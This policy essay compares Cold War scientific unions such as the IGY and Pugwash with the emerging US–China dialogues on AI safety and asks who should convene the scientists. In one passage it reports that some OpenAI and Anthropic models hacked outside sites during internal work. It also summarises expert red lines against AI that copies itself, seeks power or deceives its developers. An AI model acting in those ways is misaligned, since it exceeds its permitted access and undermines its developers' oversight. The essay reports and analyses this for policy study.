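# Nongovernmental Scientific Unions and US–China Dialogue on AI Safety

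## What scientific unions are, and how the US and China talk about AI

Scientific unions are nongovernmental international bodies, usually one for each science, through which researchers from many countries agree on standards, hold congresses and plan work too large for any one country. For example, the International Astronomical Union approves the names of planets and moons, and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry approves the names of new elements. American and Soviet scientists took part in these unions together through most of the Cold War, including years when their governments spoke little to each other. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to that history for a way to keep American and Chinese researchers in contact. Whether the unions can help depends partly on how they work and on how the two governments already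 talk about AI.

### Members, money and independence

Most unions have countries rather than individuals as members. A country joins through a single "adhering body", usually its national academy of sciences. That body appoints a committee of specialists, which sends delegates to the union's general assembly every few years. The delegates elect officers, approve the budget and set up commissions on particular problems. Scientists do the commissions' work unpaid, on top of their regular jobs, and a union may have only a handful of permanent staff.

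Each member country pays yearly dues. In many unions a country picks its own dues category, and a higher category brings more votes. The academy sends the money, which in most countries comes from the state. Grants from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and from private foundations have covered some of the unions' remaining costs.

A union is "nongovernmental" only in the sense that no treaty creates it, no ministry as such holds a seat in it, and its resolutions bind no state. Its members vary widely in their own independence. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private non-profit body that elects its own members, though Congress chartered it in 1863 and federal contracts pay for much of its work. The Soviet Academy of Sciences answered to the Council of Ministers and ran many of the country's leading research institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences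 reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. China's seat in the unions' present umbrella body belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, a federation of learned societies under Communist Party leadership. A delegate from a body this closely tied to the state may be a state employee acting on instructions. Such a delegate may not speak freely, but what they hear is more likely to reach officials, which matters a great deal if the aim is to reduce a danger between two states.

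The umbrella body began as the International Research Council, which academies of the Allied countries set up in 1919 and which at first excluded Germany and the other defeated powers. In 1931 it became the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), with both unions and national academies as members, and it kept that role throughout the Cold War. It was renamed the International Council for Science in 1998 but kept the initials ICSU. In 2018 it merged with its social science counterpart to form the International Science Council (ISC), based in Paris. Neither ICSU nor the ISC has ever had the power to give orders to a union or an academy. ICSU could appoint a committee on a problem that spanned several sciences, then ask its members to raise the money in their own countries.

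Its best-known use of that method was the International Geophysical Year (IGY), an eighteen-month joint programme of Earth observation from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries took measurements on common dates and by common methods, following a plan that a special ICSU committee, CSAGI, had drawn up with the national committees. The organisers timed it for a peak in the Sun's activity. The programme covered aurora and airglow, cosmic rays, geomagnetism, glaciology, gravity, the ionosphere, longitude and latitude, meteorology, oceanography, seismology and solar activity, and used rockets and satellites in several of these fields. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was a Soviet contribution to the IGY, and Explorer 1 was an American one. Both countries launched them on rockets derived from military missiles. People who propose scientists as go-betweens for hostile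 states usually have the IGY in mind, and its closeness to the missile programmes is one reason to compare it with AI.

### AI safety and the tracks of diplomacy

For these talks, AI safety means preventing serious harm from frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The harm can come from misuse, when someone uses a model to carry out an attack they otherwise could not, or from loss of control, when a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. It can also come from a model failing in a system that depends on it. This definition excludes copyright, bias and jobs, although governments discuss those too.

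For years, arguments about loss of control rested on theory and small experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, disclosed that some of their models had hacked outside sites during internal work. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts the episode, after which both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards. It also warns that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in several different senses. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) adds that Beijing counts threats to the regime and the party among AI's security risks. American and Chinese delegates can therefore agree on a phrase but mean different things by it.

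Diplomats sort contacts between countries into tracks. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 consists of talks among nongovernmental experts, such as academics, company researchers and retired officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials attend in a private capacity and talk with people outside government. Only Track 1 can commit a state to anything, which makes the unofficial tracks useful for trying out ideas that a government can ignore if it dislikes them. In September 2026, for example, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), their dialogue helps inform the official discussions.

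Scientific unions overlap with Track 2 dialogue but differ in purpose. People attend Track 2 meetings to discuss policy, whereas they attend a union's commission to agree on a method of measurement or plan next year's observations. Any effect on relations between their countries is a by-product. This may be a weakness, since it is not a seismology commission's role to propose a treaty, but it also lets such bodies keep meeting when a policy meeting would embarrass someone.

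### The official record from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached near San Francisco the previous November. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. The US government called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese government described them similarly. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese protested against US export controls, the rules that keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers.

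The choice of delegates explains much of this. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, supported by the science ministry and the internet and industry regulators. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and convenes Track 2 talks on AI, has an interest in better-prepared meetings, but the account fits what both governments published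 at the time. The Geopolitechs article is more favorable and treats Geneva as a preparatory meeting, but on either account the Americans came to discuss the technology and the Chinese came to discuss the relationship between the two countries.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is debatable how far unofficial talks had prepared the way for this. Geopolitechs regards it as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The one-sentence statement covers only the final decision, which leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and options that reach the person deciding.

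The subject lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Washington was lukewarm about a dialogue on AI safety, and the two governments argued mostly over chips and computing power. New models revived the subject in the spring of 2026. Singer pointed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon. At the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later, a Chinese spokesman announced an agreement "to hold dialogue between the two governments" (Xinhua 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). The White House had made no formal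 announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that some guardrails would be welcome but that competitors find them hard to agree on.

Agreement did not look likely in the months that followed. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not. In a post that many took as a signal of Beijing's conditions, China's state television network asked the Americans to separate genuine security threats from technological competition and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress noted that one report denied AI would come up at all.

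Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and the American side proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators had replaced the diplomats who led China's side in Geneva.

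The state visit from 23 to 25 September produced an agreement on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the White House maintained that both sides had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments but uses the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese readout added that "AI must be kept under human control". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups were important because they could keep disputes from escalating, although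 the summit brought no major breakthrough.

### The incident channel

People outside government had asked for the incident channel for some time. Less than three weeks after the Geneva meeting, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, urged the two countries to look to the past for inspiration. Logogram's provisional recommendations, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, give examples of what such a line would be used to report, including a malfunctioning autonomous system, the criminal theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a hijacked AI attacking infrastructure in several countries at once. The two governments already have a leaders' hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries, but according to the recommendations these lack sufficient speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For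 example, an official who answers the defence line may not understand the implications of stolen weights.

So far the governments have agreed that a channel should exist but have published little else about it. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what the threshold for an alert would be, or what either side should do after receiving one. They had also not announced a separate date for the exchange due that month.

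Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. They have no means of enforcement or verification, and they restrain neither country's AI development. It seems right to judge them as confidence-building measures. A warning line can be worth having even if it never slows a training run, but only if people at both ends would consider the same events worth a call.

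### Shenzhen, and what is left open

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent widened the agenda, saying the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the meeting as warm in manner but unresolved on chips.

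Bessent named an understanding on military AI among the main results of the trip. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said in one sentence that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions". The second commitment would, for example, allow a drone to pick its own target in a small engagement, which the first would forbid. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, Bessent did not mention a separate session of the new dialogue. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

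This changes the case for a scientific channel. When Ruhl wrote in 2024, the two governments had met once and agreed on nothing, so anyone who could keep a conversation going was filling a gap. The Center for American Progress still takes a similar view, which makes scientists a backup for when officials fail. If the governments will not engage seriously, it wants other countries, companies and civil society to keep the dialogue going, using lessons from the scientific community.

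Yet much of what the officials have left unsettled is technical. They have no shared definition of an incident. Singer observes that tests for extreme risks are immature in both countries and mostly lack common standards, and that improving them will take a good deal of research. Ministers can put the exchange of testing methods on an agenda, but somebody has to work out which methods are sound and which can be shared without giving away something dangerous. The official dialogue also began inside the trade talks, so it may well suffer if the trade truce, which runs only to 10 January 2027, fails. With the governments now talking, what is left for scientists to do, and is a body like the old unions the right place for them to do it?

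## Choosing who convenes the scientists

Before American and Chinese scientists can work on a shared definition of an AI incident or a common way of testing models, someone has to bring them together. The convener's standing determines, among other things, whether a scientist at a state institute can get permission to attend and whether anyone at home will trust the result. Scientists from hostile countries have met through four kinds of convener: scientific unions that set up special committees, eminent individuals who call conferences, think tanks in each country that run talks jointly, and governments that appoint panels.

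### How the unions organised the Geophysical Year

The idea for the International Geophysical Year (IGY) began after dinner on 5 April 1950, at the home of the physicist James Van Allen in Silver Spring, Maryland. The guest of honour was the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman. *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (Korsmo 2007) reports that Chapman and the American radio engineer Lloyd Berkner took up the idea of a third polar year, following the international campaigns of 1882–83 and 1932–33. Chapman proposed 1957–58, to coincide with the peak in solar activity. Berkner had been executive secretary of the board that coordinated research for the US armed services, and had also advised the State Department on psychological warfare. The board's panels had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years before the IGY took place.

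The proposal then moved up through existing scientific bodies. Its backers presented it at Caltech in May and at Pennsylvania State University in July. In September a joint commission on the ionosphere, from the unions for radio science, astronomy, and geodesy and geophysics, endorsed it in Brussels, and the unions took it to ICSU. In 1951 a Danish meteorologist, Johannes Egedal, argued for observations over the whole Earth rather than the poles alone, and he later suggested the new name. In May 1952 ICSU's bureau asked Ernest Herbays, secretary of the radio science union, to convene a special committee, which became CSAGI. It first met that October, and invitations went out in November to four unions and to every national body that adhered to ICSU. A plan with roots in American military research thus reached other countries as a proposal from their own unions, which probably made it easier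 to accept.

CSAGI's members, five at first and eventually thirty, represented sciences rather than countries. For each discipline, an international committee turned projects proposed by national IGY committees into a detailed programme. The national committees ran the stations and delivered the data. In many developing countries the armed forces controlled geophysics, and Korsmo writes that the success of the IGY arrangement persuaded more than one of them to leave the science to scientists.

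### Bringing in the Soviet Academy

Egedal had warned in 1951 of possible "non-cooperation of certain great nations". The Soviet Academy of Sciences was almost entirely outside ICSU. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, uses Russian archives to reconstruct how it joined. A few Soviet astronomers belonged to the International Astronomical Union as individuals, and the Soviet Union had helped to found the World Meteorological Organization, an intergovernmental body. Chapman and others considered approaching the Soviets through either body, though Bulkeley doubts that anyone tried very hard.

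Each side had reasons to hold back. In 1949 a purge of Soviet geologists, part of a campaign against foreign influence, led to at least four deaths under interrogation or in the camps. Vladimir Belousov, later a leader of the Soviet IGY, was reprimanded for citing foreign authorities on a par with Soviet ones. In the United States, congressional investigators were questioning scientists they suspected of communist sympathies. The astronomers' union then made things worse by offending the only Soviet scientists with a regular place in the unions. It had accepted an invitation to hold its 1951 assembly in Leningrad, but withdrew after Chinese troops drove the United Nations forces out of northern Korea, and met in Rome instead.

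ICSU's general secretary, F. J. M. Stratton, first invited the Academy in a letter dated 8 September 1952. Korsmo dates the invitation to 1953, but Bulkeley traced the earlier letter through the Academy's files. Three more invitations followed in 1953. The Academy's geophysics department replied warmly in January 1953, but the physics and mathematics department did not act on the letter until Alexander Topchiev, the Academy's chief scientific secretary, sent a reminder in June. Hardly any senior figure would take a position until after Stalin's death in March 1953. On 4 March 1954 the Academy's president told Chapman that it was about to join.

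Bulkeley offers several explanations. Russian scientists had played a large part in both earlier polar years, and the Academy was campaigning for more autonomy and more contact with foreigners. The government was also changing its foreign policy, and in April 1954 the foreign minister announced that the Soviet Union would join UNESCO. The Academy's records are sparse, so these motives are partly inference, but the timing suggests that the union's letters achieved little until Soviet politics changed. Because of the letters, though, the Soviets already had an offer to accept when that happened. Keeping an invitation open takes a convener little effort, and in this case the Soviets accepted after eighteen months of silence.

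The Soviet entry was muddled. In September 1954 the Academy sent eleven people to the geophysicists' assembly in Rome but named nobody for the CSAGI assembly that followed there. Four of the delegates met CSAGI's officers in a hotel room and asked that large countries such as India, China and the Soviet Union be represented. The officers explained that CSAGI took its members from the unions, not from countries, but said that an accommodation would be easy. The Soviet group then left on a research trip to the volcanoes of southern Italy. Couriers brought the working papers to Naples every evening, and the group returned in time for the closing session, where Belousov announced that the Academy hoped to take part in every branch of the programme.

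As a compromise, CSAGI let the Academy nominate two members. In 1955 the Academy sent Belousov and another geophysicist as its "representatives", ignoring what Bulkeley calls the fiction that the geophysical union chose them. By bending its rule, CSAGI gained the second largest national programme, with 223 of the world's 2,456 stations against 558 for the United States, and the Chinese academy announced its own entry later that year. However, CSAGI could not make members keep their promises. About fifty Soviet stations were late, partly because institute directors had spent IGY money on other things, and only the Academy's leadership could try to fix that.

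### Whether AI has a union

No union in the International Science Council is devoted to AI. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), founded in 1957, comes closest to the old pattern. It has one member organisation per country, including the American Automatic Control Council and the Chinese Association of Automation. Its specialists study how to keep aircraft, power stations and factories within safe limits, which is relevant to loss of control of AI, but few of them build frontier models. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), founded in 1960 with UNESCO's support, brings together computing societies. It has a technical committee on AI, which mainly runs working groups and conferences, and frontier AI companies have little reason to follow the committee's advice.

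American and Chinese researchers read and criticise each other's work at the large AI conferences, such as NeurIPS. Non-profit bodies run these conferences. Researchers submit papers and attend as individuals, not as national delegates, and academies have no vote. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a learned society that developed in the United States, also has individual rather than national members. These bodies could host a meeting on safety tests within a few months, but they have no national committees to carry out any agreements.

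The United States and China both have members in the ISC, so it could still do for AI roughly what ICSU did in 1952 by appointing a special committee and asking each side to form a national one. The difficulty would come next, because the leading American models belong to companies that have no obligation to the National Academy, whereas Soviet institutes more or less answered to the Soviet Academy or a ministry.

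China has already produced something a little like a special committee. In 2025 the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a Chinese-led grouping of academies and universities in the Belt and Road region, inaugurated the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). Its co-chairs are Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and it plans regular meetings and scientific reports. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists thirty expert members. Twenty-two work in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none work at an American university. Under the founding statement, researchers should be neutral and far-sighted, warn of risks and inform the public. These aims are uncontroversial and commit nobody to specific work. AIR Net may become a useful link between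 China and Europe or the developing countries, but it would need a very different membership to serve as a channel to the United States.

### A conference of individuals

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a warning about the hydrogen bomb that Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed. They called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert a nuclear war. Russell first planned a conference in New Delhi, but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton instead paid for a meeting at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, which 22 scientists from ten countries attended. The physicist Rotblat, one of the organisers, recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that they expected a single event and thought it would probably break up in disagreement. The participants instead found broad agreement, which Rotblat attributes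 to their scientific training and their knowledge of each other's research.

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs grew out of that meeting. They had no written constitution at first but kept to a few rules. Participants represented only themselves and met without journalists. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the leadership decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. When Rotblat and a colleague asked American and British scientists what sort of meeting they wanted, nearly all preferred small gatherings, either to clarify their own thinking or to influence governments quietly, over large meetings that issued public resolutions.

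Attending in a "personal capacity" meant less on the Soviet side. Rotblat writes that the Soviet Academy used its influence to send its best people, including physicists such as Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, who spoke their minds and whom decision-makers listened to. But Topchiev, the official who had handled the IGY letters, led the Soviet group, and according to Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site, his assistant, Vladimir Pavlichenko, also attended the first meeting. His presence may be why Pugwash's own account, reprinted in the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, counts three Soviet scientists, while Kraft and Sachse count four.

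Some Americans called Pugwash a communist front, and others called its Western members naive, or "stooges". Staff of the US Senate's internal security subcommittee wrote an analysis of the conferences. In 1995 the conservative American group Eagle Forum was still complaining, in a column titled *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, that Eaton had kept most of the meetings abroad to escape the American press. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, according to a review by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, but accusations from both sides do not prove that Pugwash was neutral.

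The Soviet government did try to use Pugwash. In 1960 Topchiev formally asked the Pugwash committee to send delegates to a world disarmament congress in Moscow. Some members were inclined to accept because they too wanted disarmament, but Rotblat thought the congress was propaganda that would discredit them in the West, and he won the argument. Afterwards Topchiev took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Rotblat himself told this story four decades later. If it is accurate, even the Soviet official who brought the request valued Pugwash as a channel more than he valued the propaganda. Western members also took precautions, inviting people from the left and the right and some with ties to their own governments.

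### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest thing to Pugwash in AI. Gardels explicitly compares the two in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, but is not a neutral source, having co-founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that hosted one of the meetings. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started the series in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, runs it. Each of the five meetings has produced a joint statement.

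The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories, including Dawn Song of Berkeley, Yi Zeng and the four founders, called for mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models, shutdown procedures for unsafe ones and more money for safety research (IDAIS 2023). In Beijing in March 2024 they went further and proposed red lines that would bar developers from building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton signed this time, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and ByteDance's head of research.

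The Venice statement of September 2024 addressed how to enforce such red lines. Its signatories, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, wanted an international body of safety authorities. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model would not cross a red line, with stricter checks once it reached an early-warning threshold. The signatories also asked for independent research funds that would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Hinton, Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, focused on systems that deceive their developers. They asked for mandatory evaluation and monitoring, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed from the start to be safe.

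The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, concentrated on misuse. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack. They asked governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact instead of voluntary promises, on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release. For biology they wanted tighter access to dangerous capabilities and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Four weeks later, at the Beijing summit, Bessent voiced the same concern about non-state actors. No public evidence shows that the scientists influenced him, and the spring's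 new models may well explain why both raised it.

Because individuals can invite whom they like, the dialogues have included company researchers who would not naturally belong to a union. They also regularly publish resolutions, which most of Rotblat's respondents did not want. A signed statement gives officials something to read, but it makes each participant answerable for the wording, and a text that everyone has to sign is likely to leave out the most useful things that experts know about their own country's models.

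Access to officials has also been uneven. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, but its accounts of the first four meetings mention no similar session with American officials. Singapore ran a broader exercise in 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including policymakers, agreed on research priorities there.

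### A pair of think tanks

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who then headed Brookings, led the first rounds. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen 2020) describes three day-long meetings, in Beijing, in Munich and, after the pandemic stopped travel, online. The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have funded the work.

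Xiao and Zhu (2024), the Tsinghua organisers, describe how the talks work in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*. The two teams jointly choose the venue, topics and participants, and hold two rounds a year, with in-person rounds in third countries. They invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. Because real cases are scarce, they discuss invented scenarios, such as the use of autonomous weapons or of a large model that advises commanders in battle. Progress was halting, but the talks stayed on schedule even when US–China relations were at their worst.

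Their most concrete product is a vocabulary of 25 terms. The working group that agreed on them could not settle how autonomy differs from intelligence. Even with agreed terms, the two teams published separate glossaries, and each has issued its own project reports. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count fourteen rounds of dialogue by June 2026.

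The American participants defend the format in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). David Edelman, a former White House official, says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that both governments can deny any connection with ideas they dislike. Officials rarely have time to discuss a single problem for a hundred hours, so outsiders do some of that work for them. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the White House, calls the official 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. Both men are describing their own project, but others can at least inspect the glossary, and could start from it when deciding which AI incidents deserve a telephone call.

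The arrangement is fragile, however, because it depends on only two national teams. If either government told its team to stay home, the talks would end, whereas British or Canadian scientists could keep a Pugwash committee going. The teams are also strong in security policy, but that expertise doesn't include testing frontier models. Adding people who can test them carries a different risk. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that Track 2 talks on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced a country's capabilities are.

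### A panel that governments appoint

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates to serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China's representative wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the expert Russia nominated helped manage a state-owned bank. A panel that has to please many governments will find it hard to avoid such doubts about whether its members really serve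 in a personal capacity.

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which presented its first report in Geneva in July. The report covered subjects from the concentration of computing power to the effects of chatbots on mental health. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Withholding recommendations protects the panel, but it leaves American and Chinese officials with an assessment and no proposal. The United States voted against the panel, so it could hardly use it as a channel to Beijing, even if individual American scientists found the reports useful. Meanwhile, China is building an intergovernmental alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement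 in July.

### Matching the convener to the work

The field is smaller than the number of bodies suggests, because the same people are active in several of them. Bengio helped found the International Dialogues and co-chairs the UN panel. Fu Ying helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and signed three of the International Dialogues' statements. Zeng also signed three and co-chairs AIR Net. A new convener that invites the same people will add little, and if one of them falls out of favour at home, several channels will suffer at once.

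The two think tanks look like the best starting point for defining an incident, since they have already negotiated definitions and report to both governments. Common testing methods need several years of work by the people who run the tests, and someone in each country to carry out what they agree. A special committee of the ISC would suit that work better, provided its national committees included company researchers. Nobody has yet shown that the companies would take part, and the seven years from Van Allen's dinner to the start of the IGY would be far too long for AI. Starting with a small working group on one kind of test would make more sense than waiting for a grand programme.

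| Convener | Whom it can invite | For whom participants speak | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union or its special committee (CSAGI) | National academies and the scientists they put forward | Their science in principle, often their academy in practice | Act quickly, or make a member deliver |
| Conference of individuals (Pugwash, International Dialogues) | Anyone willing to come, including company staff | Themselves, though some come with official approval | Commit an institution to carry out the work |
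| Pair of think tanks (Brookings–Tsinghua) | Experts and official observers from both countries | Themselves, with reports to both governments | Continue if either side withdraws |
| Government-appointed panel (UN panel on AI) | Experts from any member state, subject to a vote | Themselves, under a mandate from states | Serve as a channel for a state that rejects it |

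## Deciding who may take part

CSAGI, the committee that ran the International Geophysical Year (IGY), brought in the Soviet Academy by relaxing its membership rule. It tried to be as flexible with China, without success. The academy in Beijing joined in September 1955, spent almost two years preparing its stations, and withdrew two days before the observations began because CSAGI had admitted a committee from Taiwan. Disputes over Taiwan can still break up an international meeting. Organisers of AI meetings also have to deal with American sanctions lists and with the US and Chinese governments, which often make it hard for experts to visit each other.

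### One invitation, two academies

After the Communist victory in 1949, the new government built the Chinese Academy of Sciences from the mainland institutes of the old national academy, Academia Sinica. Academia Sinica moved to Taiwan with the Nationalist government and remained a member of ICSU, but the Beijing academy used the same Latin name. In *China and the International Geophysical Year*, Wang and Zhang (2010) reconstruct what followed, using Chinese archives and the diaries of Zhu Kezhen, the Harvard-trained meteorologist who led China's IGY committee. *首次国际地球物理年与一个中国的原则* (Zhang and Wang 2009), a longer account in Chinese, gives more detail on the Communist Party's role.

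CSAGI reportedly invited both academies in November 1952. The Beijing academy's office translated the letter and sent it to the foreign ministry, which asked what China would gain or lose, under what name it would take part, and what earlier Chinese governments had done in the two polar years. The ministry also told the academy to consult the military, which ran the weather service at the time. The scientists concluded that China should join only if the Soviet Union did. In May 1953 they drafted a polite holding reply, but the government body above them apparently did not approve it, and CSAGI received no reply.

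The Soviet decision to join the IGY settled the matter for China. Ivan Bardin, who headed the Soviet IGY committee, wrote to Beijing in March 1955, and Vladimir Belousov toured south-western China with Zhu that spring, doing his best, as Zhu put it, to "abet" the academy. In June the academy decided to take part, which, according to Bulkeley, Chapman had hoped for when the Soviets joined. Zhang and Wang found that the academy's party group first cleared a plan with the foreign ministry and the party's commission on international activities to join, and then protest or withdraw if Taiwan came in. China's withdrawal two years later therefore followed a policy set before it joined.

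On 3 September 1955 Zhu told Marcel Nicolet, CSAGI's secretary-general, that China would find it difficult to take part if the IGY included Taiwan. CSAGI replied on 8 September that the IGY was non-political and that it welcomed scientists from both Beijing and Taiwan. A day or two later it telegraphed that Taiwan had not formed an IGY committee. In these messages CSAGI neither accepted nor rejected Zhu's condition, but the telegram implied that the problem would not arise, and Beijing went ahead.

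The number of weather stations in the Chinese programme then rose from five to 90. According to Zhu, the foreign currency for new instruments came to more than twice what the Nationalists had spent on all research in a year. To build an observatory in Lhasa, the army sent trucks from Lanzhou across the Kunlun mountains, driven by Korean War veterans with submachine guns and grenades. By the spring of 1957 the academy had committed a great deal on the basis of an understanding that CSAGI had never confirmed.

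### The break in 1957

Chinese delegates attended CSAGI's conference in Barcelona in September 1956. Walter McConaughy, director of the US State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, learned from the American ambassador in Spain that Beijing was taking part and Taipei was not. He contacted the Nationalist embassy in Washington, whose staff prompted Zhu Jiahua (no relation to Zhu Kezhen), the acting president of Academia Sinica in Taipei, to apply. Both Chinese histories take this account from archival research by the historian Ronald Doel and colleagues.

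At the end of the year, Zhu Jiahua wrote to CSAGI denying that he had received an invitation, asking for one, and insisting that CSAGI remove the People's Republic from its list. In January, Nicolet reminded him of the 1952 letter and stressed that the IGY was not a government affair. Taipei submitted a hastily prepared research plan and a list of committee members on 10 February 1957, less than five months before the observations were due to begin.

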